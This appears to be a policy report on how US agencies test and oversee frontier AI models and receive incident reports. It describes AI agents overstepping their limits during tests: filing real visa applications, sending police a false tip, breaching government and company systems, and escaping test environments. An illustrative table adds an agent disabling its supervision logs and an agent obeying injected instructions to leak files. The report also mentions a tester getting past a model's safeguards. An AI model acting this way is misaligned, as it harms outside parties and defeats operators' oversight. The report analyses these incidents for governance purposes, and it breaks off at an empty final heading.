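- Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce put them under export controls on June 12, which took them off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on their security before they became available again.
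- OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI began with a limited preview on June 26, at the government's request, and launched it broadly on July 9.
- Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government access before release.

Semafor reported before the August briefing that the framework would probably mirror these earlier reviews. If so, the summer's cases are a fair guide to how it works, but no public account names a model that has gone through the finished version.

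No one has published how the NSA and the Commerce center divide the testing. The order lets the NSA Director decide coverage but leaves open who runs the tests behind that decision. The center has the agreements with the companies and has continued to test. About a week after the order, administration officials told the center to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. The most likely arrangement is that the center does much of the hands-on work and the NSA judges the results against its classified threshold, but that is a guess based on the two agencies' roles.

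The political leadership also differs from what the order sets out. 高 reports that as of early August the White House had put no single department or official in charge, and that Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the work jointly. Under section 3, the leads consult Cairncross and Lutnick. The NSA and CISA share the lead under the order, but their heads are not among the three.

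### Is it a license?

Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks that the administration has built a licensing system and called it something else. He made the argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and again in October in a Lawfare essay whose title makes the same charge.

Conner bases his argument on the events of June and July. Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, Commerce used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public use. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," the company wrote of the government, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad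 launch, which followed the next day. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but he thinks that together they let the president set the standard a model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it knew that Commerce had just removed Anthropic's models from public use.

People with quite different politics describe the testing arrangement in similar terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues against regulation, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". An AI executive, speaking anonymously to Politico, called it "European-style", as The Next Web recounts. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described a system of soft compliance in which a developer has no real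 room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

The administration's answer is that the framework is voluntary, and the order does say so. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes the disclaimer seriously enough to say that it "slams the door" on an "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. (The same article adds that the benchmark would make a good foundation for a compulsory regime, if a later government wanted one.)

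Defense One overstates the disclaimer when it describes the order as forbidding agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. The disclaimer says only that nothing "in this section" authorizes licensing, which leaves powers outside the section unchanged. Section 5 of the order expressly preserves whatever authority the law already gives to departments. Commerce's action on June 12 was therefore compatible with the disclaimer, and export controls normally work by requiring a license before a company supplies the controlled item abroad. In Anthropic's case, the government's power came from a different law and from BIS, an office that section 3 leaves out, so it was not "de facto."

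OpenAI's case is better evidence for Conner, because the government seems to have made a request there, not issued a formal order. The request also went beyond section 3, which provides for government access to the model before trusted partners get it but gives officials no say over the public launch. The broad release came 13 days after the preview. That delay was shorter than the 30 days of government access the order allows, but the company had not planned on it.

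In practice, the largest developers needed the government's agreement for two launches in the summer of 2026. It is still unclear whether the framework finished in August works the same way, but a few facts would largely settle the question.

The best test of the two descriptions would be a developer refusing to share a covered model and launching it on its own schedule. If the developer suffered no consequences, the administration's description would be right; if it faced export controls or lost a contract, Conner's would be. No such refusal is on the public record, but that is consistent with both descriptions, since companies could be happy to cooperate or afraid not to.

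It is also unclear why Commerce acted on June 12. The account in The Next Web suggests that security concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive prompted the action. Conner concedes that it may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The controls may have been an emergency measure, imposed because officials found a dangerous flaw and lifted once Anthropic fixed it, or they may have been meant to punish a company that had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, which would also have warned other companies. Before the August briefing, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask for the basis of the restrictions and the criteria for judging models.

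Accounts also differ on who chose OpenAI's early users. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government who was participating. The Next Web describes roughly 20 "government-approved partners", and another account says officials cleared them one by one. The difference matters because requiring government approval for each customer would be licensing rather than reporting, even if the document calls it something else.

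The framework's text would show whether officials can extend a review or set conditions for release. But even if it gives them no such powers, Tillipman argues, government purchasing could put pressure on companies to take part, without anyone acting in bad faith. An agency that buys AI could give a bidder extra credit for having gone through the review, and later make the review a minimum condition. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, followed roughly that path. It began as White House guidance and soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress eventually wrote it into law. The order also begins to create a market for covered models by directing CISA to help agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities get access to them where appropriate. Many of the resulting solicitations and contract clauses would be public, unlike the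 framework, so a requirement to take part could show up there first.

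## Who in Washington receives reports of AI incidents?

A developer can report a model's misbehavior to at least four federal offices: the Super Intelligence Force, NIST, the NSA and CISA. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no federal law clearly requires the developer to tell any of them when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser) breaks out of a test. The Super Intelligence Force has demanded reports most strongly, while the other three agencies have published the most precise guidance on what to report.

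### A task force without a statute

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social in early October 2026. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), it had no statutory authority, budget or place in the structure of government. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

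Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs also have other jobs:

- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
- Emil Michael is the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started the 120-day period. The charter could not give the task force power over private companies, and Trump does not seem to have signed an order delegating any to it. Its leaders do have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC, for instance, had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments.

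At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's outside science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). In an interview with Curi (2026) for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Kupor suggested that the work might end with regulation divided among several agencies, and argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete at once.

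For now the administration relies heavily on the accord that AI companies signed at the White House on September 29. It is one page long and has no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. Stan reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

Kupor and other officials think the accord has more force than it appears to, because a board that learns of a danger through outside audits and direct reports can get into serious trouble under securities law if it misleads investors about it. But the accord sends this information to the board, and an agency might not see it until it came out in a lawsuit.

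### Twenty visa applications

The task force made its first demand because a test went wrong at Anthropic. The company had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill out. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, Hoefer recounts. The model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

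Anthropic discovered the applications in late September. It told the State Department on October 8 and the task force on October 9 (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Late on October 9, it published a report on several such incidents. Some involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, which Anthropic did not name because some of those affected had asked it not to (IANS, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*). In another case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

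Anthropic had dealt with an earlier group of incidents much faster. In July it reviewed transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had affected outside organizations. It stopped all such tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble, identified the three cases the next day, a Friday, and notified the organizations on Monday.

| Anthropic incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it notified those affected |
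|---|---|---|---|
| Three cases in cybersecurity tests | By July 23 | July 24 | July 27 |
| False homicide tip | July | Late September | Early October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 |

Most of the delay in the visa case came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. The May application went unnoticed for about four months, and Anthropic then took at least eight days to tell the State Department. A duty to report immediately upon discovery could have prevented the second delay, but Anthropic would have found the application sooner only by monitoring the tests more closely. The Philadelphia police criticized both kinds of delay when they objected that detecting and reporting the false tip took about two months.

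Other companies have been slower to report incidents after discovering them. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. Google took nearly two months to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

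### What the October 9 statement required

The task force's leaders responded to Anthropic's disclosure the same day. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote in a statement that Curi and colleagues printed in full. "It is a critical national security obligation." Officials told the reporters that they were now mandating disclosure. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But according to the White House, nobody discussed new laws or rules at the task force's meeting six days later.

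These reports are compatible because the leaders used mandatory language but had not made a rule. They cited Trump's creation of the task force and a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading labs, presumably the September accord, but no statute, regulation or executive order.

The accord only weakly supports a duty to report. Published descriptions of it cover internal controls and audits, not notifying the government, and a company that broke it would face no penalty. It also does not bind companies that never signed it, such as Microsoft and Amazon, whereas the task force addressed its demand to all "SI companies" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). A company that ignored the statement would therefore not break any federal reporting rule.

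Even a company that wanted to comply would find the statement hard to follow exactly, because it does not define an incident, give a deadline in hours or name an office to receive the reports. BIS had settled all the equivalent points in its 2024 draft rule, and even specified how many days a company had to correct an incomplete answer.

Besides a report, the leaders told Anthropic they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", along with help for the affected organizations and any Americans who had been harmed. They wanted all companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement and adopt safeguards against a repeat. Some of these demands can conflict. Anthropic could not be fully transparent to the public while honoring some agencies' requests not to be named.

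### The October 16 guidance

A week after the statement, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its wording is much more precise than the statement's, but this time the government did not claim it was compulsory. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

By their definition, a control incident happens when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break through limits its operator has set, either to define the task or to keep humans in control. The limits can be implicit, so the visa applications would seem to count even if nobody had told the model to stay off the real website. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably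 foreseeable risk of one.

Here is how the definitions would probably apply to tests at Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples.

| What happens | Classification |
|---|---|
| An agent that should be using a practice website submits a form on the real one | Control incident |
| The agent tries to reach the real website, but a firewall stops it | Near-miss |
| The agent switches off the logs that Larkspur uses to supervise it | Control incident, even though nobody outside Larkspur is affected |
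| An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them and leaks files | Not primarily a control incident, because an adversary gave the instructions; probably an ordinary cybersecurity incident |

The agencies do not define "significant" and list severity scores as a subject for future work. The NSA's announcement makes the definition less clear by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA 2026), which might exclude the case of the disabled logs. The guidance is the better text to follow because it is more complete and explicitly includes incidents that affect no outside party, but a company looking for a reason not to report could quote the announcement.

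Three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Reports to the government go to NIST, the NSA and CISA, and cover near-misses as well as incidents, according to Hoefer. The agencies also advise developers to set up channels for reports from outsiders. A hacked company may notice an incident before the developer does, and such a channel would give it a clear place to report.

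These channels are only partly a reporting system in the usual sense. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, distinguishes information sharing, which is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a "designated government body or authority". The October channels have elements of both. Developers can give notice of a particular event, but they can choose among three agencies and don't have to contact any of them.

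### Which office should a developer contact?

The affected organization should hear first, or at least as soon as anyone else. A cautious developer would then tell the Super Intelligence Force, because its leaders have asked for immediate disclosure and Anthropic has already reported to it.

The choice among the other three is less clear, but their usual work suggests a way to divide the reports:

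- CISA, if an agent got into a civilian agency's systems or a private company's network.
- The NSA, if the incident touched military systems or those of a defense contractor.
- NIST, through its testing center CAISSI, if the failure stayed inside the lab and the main question is how the model got around its controls.

Under this approach, Anthropic would have reported the visa case to the State Department, the task force and CISA. A developer that is unsure where to report can send the same report to all three, which takes little effort and avoids relying on one office to forward it to another. State laws may require a separate report with its own deadline.

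### The protocol and the offer of leniency

At the October 15 meeting, the task force put Emil Michael in charge of making this simpler by designing a system through which labs would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would cover more than the guidance does. For example, a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards, would not normally count as a control incident because a person is directing the misbehavior. Unless Michael adopts the agencies' definitions for part of his system, developers will have to classify the same events in two ways.

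He was still working on the protocol with companies in mid-November, and no version seems to be public yet. It may well be light. Curi counts Michael among the officials wary of slowing model development or of new rules that reduce competition, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight.

In November the task force turned from warnings to leniency. Eastland reported that on November 12 it advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months. The White House does not seem to have published a text of the advice, and retellings have made it sound firmer than it was. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, describes a "12-month liability safe harbor" that the task force officially announced on November 14. It also says that the meeting took place behind closed doors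 on a Thursday, which fits November 12, and that officials "advised" and "urged" agencies to act.

A safe harbor is normally a written rule that tells a company what it must do to be protected, and from what. Advice to agencies gives a company much less protection. An agency can usually choose which cases to bring, so it could decide to be lenient with developers that report. But it can't stop an injured person from suing or a state from enforcing its own law.

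The 12 months also protect companies less than they seem to. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so an agency could wait until November 2027 and then pursue a company over an incident the company reported in December 2026. A company's lawyers would want a written promise that covers the incident permanently, even if the policy changes. They would also want to know whether the advice affects the FTC's open investigation, which Ferguson's attendance at the November meeting does not settle.

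No new recipient for reports emerged in early December. In testimony to two House Oversight subcommittees, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, called for congressional leadership on cybersecurity. On December 5, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed how it tests models. The task force had asked for this kind of fix, which is also relevant to the months when nobody noticed the visa applications.

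### Candor against accountability

The argument for leniency is that liability discourages frank reports. If honesty exposes companies to liability, they will write reports that are accurate but contain very little information.

The think tank GovAI takes this problem seriously, but leniency is only a small part of its solution. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, recommends piloting safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends that governments:

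- make reporting of near-misses mandatory, and cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events
- specify what data developers must keep, and make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it
- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

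The federal government has taken up parts of this list. The October guidance covers near-misses and events during training and testing, but it is voluntary, and the November advice resembles the safe harbor. Most of the accountability is missing. GovAI's package would protect a company in return for a report that outsiders could check, whereas a company may now get some protection for a report that it writes itself, and no investigator has to check whether it left anything out.

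GovAI's package is also open to reasonable objections. Near-misses are hard to define, and a company that runs millions of tests could either send an agency too many trivial reports or use the vagueness to send none. An independent investigator would need access to sensitive systems and unreleased models, which creates another place secrets could leak from. Kupor's objection to static rules also applies, since a list of data that developers must preserve could quickly go out of date. A badly drafted safe harbor would let a company escape responsibility for serious harm by being the first to report it.

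Aviation has a well-tested compromise. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. If a pilot files within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation, but accidents and crimes aren't covered. The system works partly because NASA doesn't punish pilots. The Super Intelligence Force would fit that role poorly, because one of its vice chairs heads an agency that is investigating two of the companies the force wants to hear from. NIST would be a better recipient, since it has no enforcement powers over developers. Anonymity would be harder to copy, though, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, and readers could often guess which developer a report was about.

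Fear of liability also may not explain the recent delays. OpenAI said that in the Australian case it had waited to finish its internal investigation, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Companies have an incentive to give the more innocent reason, so this isn't conclusive. But if OpenAI's account is right, a short deadline for a preliminary notice would have helped more than a promise of leniency. Anthropic reported the visa applications a month before the November advice, while the FTC was already investigating the company.

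*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) instead proposes deadlines and investigative powers. A developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and would have legal authority to get the information needed to find the cause. The first report could be short because the agency would not depend on the developer to volunteer the rest. Unusually, the proposal defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the safety argument the developer wrote before releasing the model. This avoids disputes about what is "significant", but it only works if developers have to write safety arguments.

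Without such a power, officials can only ask companies for information. After Anthropic's August response, Representative Casar wrote to the company again to request its internal rules on when to report incidents to the government and those affected, but a company does not have to answer a letter from one member of Congress.

Both leniency and deadlines depend on a developer knowing what its model is doing. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting also has to cover open models and the agents people build from them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that it could adapt its strategy as it spread. The developer of a model that anyone can download may have no logs of such an attack, so the first useful report would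 probably come from a victim.

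## What can each department do on its own authority?

Commerce has the broadest powers over AI developers. It can make them answer industrial surveys, and it can require a license before they share certain technology with foreigners. The other departments can make demands only in particular circumstances, such as when a developer sells to the military, exports weapons technology or handles nuclear secrets. No department clearly has the power to make a company hand over an unreleased model for testing.

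### Commerce

BIS can survey companies under the DPA only as long as Congress keeps renewing that law. Its power over exports is more secure, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date. BIS can also use this power quickly by issuing interim final rules, which normally take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Commerce released an interim final rule on AI chips on November 16, 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

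BIS can control a single company's exports without a new rule by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company privately that it now needs a license for certain exports. A letter to Anthropic on June 12 covered any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Commerce lifted the requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

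A company that applies for an export license has to tell BIS what it wants to export and to whom, though the license requirement is not itself a reporting duty. The threat of a license requirement can also persuade companies to share information. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could make the next developer come forward. S&P Global (2026) reported Kessler's answer that any developer ignoring the process in the June order now knows that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. His answer weakens the administration's claim that the process is voluntary, at least for models that BIS can restrict.

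The scope of BIS's authority is disputed. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. Giving them to a foreign employee in California can count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send prompts to the company's servers and get answers back, and BIS has traditionally treated this kind of cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was insufficient.

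Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If the answers are enough to copy the model's abilities, giving someone access to it starts to look like transferring technology. The Harvard essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with difficulty, work backward from a program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat sharing the program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

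Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, for example if they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. This might justify blocking those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the company's filters don't work, and Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether they do. David Sacks said that a tester had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about. A control on weights would probably survive a legal challenge, but the case for a control on ordinary use looks much weaker.

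BIS holds Commerce's compulsory powers but relies on the AI expertise of NIST, another Commerce agency, to judge technical disputes about AI models. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of the models, he said that was the job of NIST's testing center, CAISI.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, stayed inside NIST when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganized it in 2025, according to slides from NIST (2025). It leads only unclassified evaluations, and it can test American developers' unreleased models only if they consent through voluntary agreements. It could assess GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, without an agreement because the developer had published the weights.

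The rest of NIST also relies on persuasion. In May 2026 it gathered more than 400 people to discuss how to manage AI incidents and published their findings in November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Companies can ignore the standards from such work unless a law or contract adopts them.

Even with both offices, Commerce can't make a developer run safety tests or fix the problems they reveal. Its export powers also don't cover a model that only US citizens and permanent residents use.

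### State

The State Department controls exports of military equipment and related technical data under the Arms Export Control Act. Companies that make items on its munitions list generally have to register with the department even if they never export anything. A developer that built a model specially to guide missiles would probably have to register, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would not, even if the military also used it.

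The State Department's expertise is in foreign governments, not in how AI models work. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) assigns it to write the strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI. State would also be a natural channel to a foreign government when an American model causes trouble abroad, as when OpenAI's agent breached the Australian Medicare portal.

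The State Department has no general power over American developers. After Anthropic's model filed the 20 visa applications, State could reject them, and its own agents can investigate visa fraud. But the power to investigate a suspected crime does not include a right to regular reports, and State could not have required Anthropic to disclose what its other models were doing.

### Defense and the NSA

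The Defense Department gets most of its power over AI companies from being a customer. It can write reporting duties into its contracts, and many of its suppliers already have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them.

NSPM-11 goes further by directing the national security agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the troops depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that accepted such a clause would have to report such changes before making them. If Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, sold a model to the Air Force under this kind of clause, it would have to tell the Air Force before retraining that model, but would not have to report a much more capable one it was building for the public.

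The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects those policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). A supplier that repeatedly hid changes to its model could therefore lose its defense business. For some developers that would be a bigger threat than a fine, but these rules don't affect developers with no government contracts.

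Defense's technical knowledge of AI security is mostly at the NSA. In 2023, General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced an AI Security Center to bring together its work on AI security, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. It is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the center's job as promoting secure AI in national security systems and among defense suppliers, with a "hacker mindset".

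Under NSPM-11, the NSA can offer developers intelligence about attackers, joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff, but it limits these partnerships to "willing" companies. The NSA Director can also designate covered frontier models, though this power doesn't oblige a developer to provide a model.

### Energy

The Energy Department's laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so their scientists can recognize when a model gives a dangerous answer about such weapons. Few people outside government could do this reliably, and most of those who could would be unable to discuss it.

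Energy also controls "Restricted Data." Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, this category includes information about the design of nuclear weapons, no matter who produces it, unless the government has declassified it. Most other classified information comes from the government or its contractors. On a literal reading of the Act, a model that worked out a nuclear weapon design from public physics papers would have produced Restricted Data, and its developer might have to protect it.

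The government has rarely tested this idea against private parties. In 1979 it got a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. No higher court ruled on whether the law could restrain a publisher in this way. The Justice Department would have to bring any similar case involving an AI model.

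The Act also lets Energy control exports of nuclear technology. It does not give the department a general right to inspect commercial models for nuclear secrets, so Energy needs developers to provide their models voluntarily for testing. If no one at Larkspur has the right clearance, Energy may be able to tell the company that a model failed, but not which answer was dangerous or why.

### The intelligence agencies

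The Director of National Intelligence has very little legal power over companies and cannot fine a developer or write rules for the AI industry. Congress created the office in 2004 to coordinate the intelligence agencies and give the president a combined picture of threats. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it expressly denied the agency police and subpoena powers. The FBI is an exception because it also enforces the law, so it can investigate a developer it suspects of a crime.

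The intelligence agencies' most useful knowledge is about other countries. NSPM-11 directs the DNI to prioritize collecting and analyzing information about foreign AI that threatens the United States. For example, the agencies might discover a foreign intelligence service's attempt to steal a developer's model weights before the developer does.

Intelligence agencies have much less freedom to look at the developer itself. The main rules are in Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it, so OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the same protections as a citizen. The agencies can collect, keep and share information about US persons only in certain categories and under procedures that the Attorney General approves. Inside the country, they must use the least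 intrusive methods feasible. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, to wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes.

The permitted categories include information that someone provides with consent, so a voluntary incident report creates little legal difficulty for the agency that receives it. But if a developer declines to report, the agencies can't simply spy on it to find out what happened. They could learn something about the company by watching foreign hackers who had broken into it, but the Attorney General's procedures would limit what they could do with that information.

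Because of this division, intelligence chiefs do not usually lead domestic oversight. In the 1970s, Senate investigators found that the CIA, the FBI and the NSA had spied on Americans, including civil rights and antiwar activists, and the resulting laws and orders were meant to keep foreign intelligence out of domestic life. A regulator, by contrast, needs to monitor domestic companies continuously. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump's choice of Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force put the DNI in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

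Choosing Clayton to chair the task force makes more sense because of his experience than because of his office. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he has far more experience than most intelligence chiefs in making companies disclose information. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes someone who calls him "a problem-solver with good instincts". The next DNI might not have that experience, and chairing a task force gives neither Clayton nor a successor subpoena power.

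Companies also have a practical reason to care who chairs the task force, because there seems to be no public rule on whether a report to it can end up in intelligence files or how long it could stay there. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration pays "lip service" to privacy law in its national security work on AI.

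### Treasury and CISA

The Treasury can use economic sanctions to prohibit developers from serving particular people or countries, and can demand records of dealings that the sanctions cover. The Harvard essay notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud services. However, IEEPA, the law behind most sanctions, protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment, so a developer selling a stake to a foreign investor may face detailed questions about its technology. The department knows a great deal about finance and banks' security, but it has no similar power over a developer whose investors and customers are all American.

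CISA specializes in defending networks. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that CISA's binding directives cover civilian federal systems. In 2022 Congress also told CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents. Under that law, a power company attacked by a runaway AI agent might have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would not have to report merely because it built the agent.

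### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25. It divided the testing of frontier models by type of danger and level of secrecy, in an attempt to combine these different kinds of expertise.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
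|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Commerce | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy | Energy |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Commerce | Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce to write a plan |
| Models acting autonomously | Commerce | Nobody named |

Commerce's AI Safety Institute was the main contact for developers, so that companies would not have to deal with each agency separately. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on advice about fixing it. Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

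The instructions for Energy's nuclear evaluations were the most detailed. The department had to build automated tests and a way for experts to question a model. It had to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model and, where appropriate, test a version modified to be more dangerous. At least once a year, it had to report its findings to the president and recommend any corrective action.

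Suppose Larkspur had given Energy a model on June 1, 2025. Energy would have had until July 1 to finish its initial evaluation and until July 31 to share the results with the institute. Larkspur could have released the model at any time in those 60 days, because NSM-25 made the testing voluntary. Even the memorandum's instruction to test at least two frontier models before release was "subject to private sector cooperation".

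The U.S. AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on November 20, 2024. Its founding members came from Defense (including the NSA), Energy and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The State Department and the DNI were not founding members. The institute would chair the taskforce, and members would develop tests and run red-team exercises together.

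The Biden administration had little time to use this arrangement. The earliest deadline for building new tests was February 21, 2025, a month after Trump took office. Trump left NSM-25 in place for over a year, and under him TRAINS grew to more than 10 agencies by May 2026. That month, *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described TRAINS as the group that would evaluate models under Commerce's new agreements with developers.

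### What still operates

NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026. The offices that did the testing did not depend on NSM-25, and two of them clearly survive. The NSA announced its center a year before the memorandum, and Commerce created its center, CAISI, separately. According to NIST, CAISI was still evaluating models in late 2026 and was seeking comments until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. CAISI still lists Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as partners in its evaluations.

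The fate of TRAINS is less clear. NIST last updated its page about the task force on May 4, a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25, and there seems to have been no public statement about it since. Agencies don't need a presidential memorandum to cooperate, so it may well continue, perhaps under another name.

The instructions that coordinated the agencies are gone. NSM-25 required agencies to share results with Commerce within 30 days, and it required Energy to meet a deadline for nuclear evaluations and report on them every year. NSPM-11 replaces these duties with tasks that are mostly about the government's own use of AI. For example, the NSA and the DNI had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The memorandum is not addressed to Commerce, which had the central role in 2024.

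The most worrying loss is the public instruction for Energy to test AI models for nuclear dangers. The June order on pre-release testing covers hacking, and CAISI's published mission mentions chemical and biological dangers, but neither that order nor the public text of NSPM-11 directs Energy to check commercial models for nuclear dangers. NSPM-11's classified annex may do so, and Energy's laboratories can continue such tests with developers' consent. But outsiders can no longer cite a public instruction and ask whether Energy has followed it.

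### Where powers overlap, and where nobody has them

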